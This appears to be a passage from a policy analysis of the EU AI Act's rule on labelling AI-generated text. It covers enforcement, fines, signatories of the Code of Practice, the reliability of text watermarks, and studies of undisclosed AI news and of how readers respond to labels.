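Media groups also warn, in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines*, that visual clutter from too many labels could make reliable media look unreliable. EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, asked for proportionate labelling and cited its members' editorial standards. Both statements mainly concern deep fakes, so they only indirectly support the exception for text.

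Press publishers distinguish media that take editorial responsibility from "pure AI media" without human oversight. EMMA and ENPA argue that a newspaper should not lose its protection under the Media Freedom Act for carrying AI-generated weather updates or stock market tickers. That makes sense for deciding whether the newspaper as a whole deserves protection, but Article 50(4) applies to each text, so an automated market report that nobody has reviewed may need a label even in a reputable newspaper.

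Journalists' organisations have not always favoured exceptions. During the negotiations on the Act in 2023, the European Federation of Journalists and authors' groups supported mandatory labelling of all AI-generated content, according to *Transparency must be put back at the heart of the AI Act*, a statement on the website of NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association. These groups were defending writers and artists against AI companies, while the Nordic unions were defending newsrooms against state supervision, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

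Press freedom is the best argument against detailed records. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists fear that authorities could use such records to oversee editorial decisions indirectly. They propose a presumption that certain legally responsible media exercise editorial control. Their concern about state access to newsroom records is more persuasive than this proposal, which would go too far if nobody could rebut the presumption, because the Act requires actual review or control as well as responsibility.

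Editorial independence does not explain why the final Code also exempts organisations outside the media from recording the date of a review and the version approved. A listed company or a seller of food supplements has no comparable claim to that independence and could keep these records with little effort. The Code still allows signatories to keep additional records, and companies outside the media would be wise to do so, since they may otherwise be unable to prove that anyone reviewed a disputed text.

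## How is the duty enforced, and do labels help readers?

A publisher that leaves out a label may have to justify this to a market surveillance authority, the body (usually national) that supervises compliance with the AI Act. These authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, anyone with grounds to believe that a publisher has broken the rule may complain. A reader, a rival newspaper or a campaign group can therefore complain without having suffered harm.

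The AI Office has only a small role. It supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and it can enforce the text rule only if that company is also the deployer. For example, the AI Office would be responsible if OpenAI used ChatGPT to publish unreviewed articles on public health, but the national authority would be responsible if a newspaper did the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions.

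The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the authorities' powers, including remote monitoring, access to providers' documentation and source code, corrective measures and penalties. Much of this comes from product safety law and suits a faulty product better than an unlabelled article. In a dispute about text, the most useful step is probably to request information from the publisher about how it labels and reviews its texts.

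### How high the fines can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, which makes a large difference:

| Hypothetical publisher | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small local news site | €2 million | €60,000 | €60,000 |
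| Regional newspaper group, too big to count as small or medium-sized | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| International media group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

EU institutions face fines of at most €750,000. Actual fines should usually be far lower than these limits, because authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, how well the publisher cooperated and whether a smaller company could survive the fine. Consumer and data protection authorities keep their own powers, so a misleading health article could lead to a second case under a different law.

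### Many countries were late

The Act required member states to name two authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had named both authorities: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more, including France, Germany and Poland, had a bill, an announcement or only one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named none.

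The Institute's count of nine may be too high for the text rule. For Denmark, it relied on a 2025 law that probably covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. On 6 August, four days after the text rule began to apply, the Danish digital ministry said that it was still working on naming supervisors for the transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that people who find an unlabelled deep fake have no real way to complain. This is presumably also true for people who find unlabelled text.

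Some of these countries will have caught up since. Still, no complaint or fine over AI-generated text seems to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and authorities may be handling complaints that nobody has publicised.

### What signing the Code changes

If a publisher has signed the Code, the authorities concentrate on whether it has followed the Code and may treat its efforts as a reason to lower a fine. Publishers that have not signed have to justify their own measures and may receive more requests for information.

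According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a publisher cannot sign up to only some of the commitments, so if it wants the benefits for text, it must also accept the Code's rules on deep fakes. A senior executive must sign, and the organisation can withdraw later by letter.

Krisztina Rozgonyi, a media policy researcher quoted in the Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), suggests that smaller outlets may now have to write down editorial policies that they previously followed informally. Written policies will make it easier for an outlet to answer an authority's questions whether or not it has signed the code of practice, so they may matter more to small newsrooms than signing.

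By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 219 had signed Section 2, the part for deployers. Only about a dozen of them are news publishers, nearly all from Lithuania (15min, Delfi, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt) or Greece (Alter Ego Media, Dimokratia.gr, Estianews.gr and several smaller sites). Greece was one of the countries without an authority in June. Local branches of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 signatures, slightly more than the news publishers.

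The public bodies include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania, Barcelona Provincial Council and Harghita County Council in Romania. No public broadcaster, international news agency or large western European newspaper group is on the list. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed only Section 1, which is for providers.

The big publishers that have not signed the Code may still be following the rule. A newspaper whose editors check every article can rely on the editorial exception without signing, and has little to gain from commitments about labels it does not expect to use. But because these publishers are absent, one can learn little from the Code about how most European newsrooms handle AI text.

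### Can a watermark reveal a breach?

Readers can't reliably recognise AI text by eye, so an authority needs other evidence, such as the machine-readable marking that providers must add. For text, this is usually a statistical watermark. As Stan explains, a language model chooses each word from several reasonable options. A watermarking system uses a secret key to split those options into two groups, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Someone with the key can then count how often the text uses the favoured group.

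Watermarks work poorly on short texts because chance can more easily produce the same pattern. Suppose ordinary text uses favoured words half of the time and watermarked text uses them 60 per cent of the time. A 500-word watermarked article would then contain about 300 favoured words instead of 250, and chance alone would produce 300 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary articles. A 30-word watermarked alert would contain about 18 instead of 15, and chance would produce at least 18 in almost one in five ordinary alerts.

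*Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark is based on SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published. The watermark applies worldwide. It covers all of Anthropic's newer models and, less reliably, some older ones if the user changes certain settings.

Authorities can now use a detector, which they could not do in mid-August. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. But Anthropic's free online checker works on files, not text, and in late November Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for the mark.

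A positive result doesn't prove that Claude wrote a text, because even a text it only proofread can carry the mark. A missing mark also proves little, according to Anthropic. Paraphrasing, translation or heavy editing can remove it, and another company's model may not add one. When Search Engine Journal compared providers, Google was marking text from its Gemini app, but OpenAI listed only images and audio as supported. That may have changed, because the extra time for existing systems ended on 2 December.

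To establish a breach, an authority has to answer several questions, and a watermark helps with only one of them:

| Question | Where the answer could come from |
| --- | --- |
| Did AI write or alter the text? | A watermark, a detector or the publisher |
| Did AI do more than standard editing? | Earlier drafts, or the publisher's record of its prompts |
| Does the text inform the public on a matter of public interest? | The text itself |
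| Did a person review its substance? | The publisher's records or staff |
| Does anyone hold editorial responsibility? | The legal notice or national media law |

The hardest question is whether an editor reviewed the text, because the published article doesn't show this and the Code doesn't require a record of each review. Authorities will probably find it easier to prove breaches by sites that publish far more than their staff could read, or that name no responsible publisher.

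### How much AI-written news goes undisclosed?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where the Act's rule does not normally apply. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The study used Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for typical features of AI writing and needs no watermark. Pangram classified 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed human and AI writing.

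Few of the flagged articles are likely to be false alarms. Pangram's developer reports that it wrongly flags about 0.001 per cent of human-written news texts, but independent researchers found a rate of 0.08 per cent. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before or within days of ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged in the main sample would be false alarms.

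This is good enough to estimate how common AI text is, but not to punish a particular newspaper. A second detector, GPTZero, matched only 78 per cent of Pangram's AI labels in a test on 500 such articles, perhaps because the two classify mixed texts differently.

The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had a policy that banned it. AI use was much more common at papers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3 per cent) than at larger ones (1.7 per cent). By topic, it was most common in weather reports (27.7 per cent).

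None of this shows how many articles would have broken the European rule, because an editor may have checked many of them. But Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles classified as AI-generated and 100 classified as human-written for false or unsupported claims, such as invented quotes and wrong statistics. Such claims appeared in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. A review that includes fact-checking, as the Guidelines require, should have caught many of these errors. Many of the 41 articles therefore probably had no such review, and in the EU, those without one would have needed a label if they were about public affairs.

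Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of European newspapers, though the Media and Journalism Research Center's planned study of newsrooms could fill part of this gap. The American figures are a reason to look for undisclosed AI text in Europe, but they are a poor guide to how much there is. European editors may be more careful, or may use AI more now than American editors did in mid-2025.

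### Do labels help readers?

Russell and colleagues cite American surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 76 per cent of respondents considered it highly important to know whether AI had produced a text, and 56 per cent said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. Experiments are a better test of how readers respond to labels, since people do not always react as they expect to.

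*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels had almost no effect on how persuasive a message was. The researchers showed Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it and another that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label. The version published in 2026 reports 1,601 participants.

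The messages changed participants' views of the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. More than nine in ten participants in the labelled groups believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Age, education, political party and experience with AI made no difference to this result.

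So the label informed people of the text's origin but did not make them more sceptical. That is not a failure if the message is accurate, and PsyPost, a psychology news site, points out that these messages were deliberately factual and logical. It also notes that the data reflect Americans' attitudes in 2024. The experiment did not test whether a label would make readers check a different kind of text, such as an unreviewed news article with an invented quote.

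The Debrief reports on researchers who labelled both correct and false information as AI-generated. The label made correct information less credible and false information more credible, the opposite of what a regulator would want. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labels did not affect judged accuracy, so other researchers need to replicate it before policymakers rely on it. But it is a good reason to test labels on false claims as well as true ones.

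Several studies have found that AI labels reduce the credibility of news. *More Human or More AI?*, a 2026 paper on how to display the roles of people and AI in news production, attributes part of this effect to wording. Studies it reviews found that a plain "AI-generated" label makes people less willing to believe and share headlines because they assume no human was involved. The Code's basic "AI" label could have the same effect on an article in which AI rewrote a single paragraph.

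More detail does not necessarily solve this. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses a controlled experiment with 34 news readers. Trust fell when readers saw detailed disclosures that described human oversight and editorial accountability and explained how to report errors. One-line labels did not lower trust, but they left some readers searching the article for signs of AI. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the short labels. Still, it offers some support for the Code's choice of a short label, and suggests that a publisher may lose trust even when it tells readers that an editor has checked the text.

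Labels can also affect how people read unlabelled articles. A reader who is used to seeing "AI" above some articles may conclude that people wrote the rest. That conclusion is unsafe because the editorial exception allows entirely AI-written articles to go unlabelled. Experiments on this inference seem to be lacking. Readers in Prajod's account suggested explicit "no AI" labels, which would remove the ambiguity, but the Act does not provide for them.

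### Do publishers have a reason to avoid the label?

The argument that the editorial exception encourages fact-checking depends on publishers seeing the label as a disadvantage. No study yet shows that publishers review AI text to avoid the label, and most of the evidence on trust comes from outside the EU, mainly the United States. The size of the incentive is also uncertain, because the short labels in Prajod's account did not lower trust.

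Whether review is worthwhile depends on the text. A newspaper that already edits its political coverage can use the exception at no extra cost. A site that publishes 1,000 automated weather reports a month would need about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each, roughly a full-time job. It would probably label the reports instead, particularly if its readers don't mind whether AI wrote them. The labelling requirement is most likely to change a publisher's behaviour in cases between these two, such as AI-written articles on local politics that an editor could check but currently does not.

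A publisher could also omit the label and falsely claim that the text was reviewed. This has no consequences for the publisher unless someone finds out, and an authority would currently struggle to prove the claim false without the publisher's records or a staff member willing to talk.
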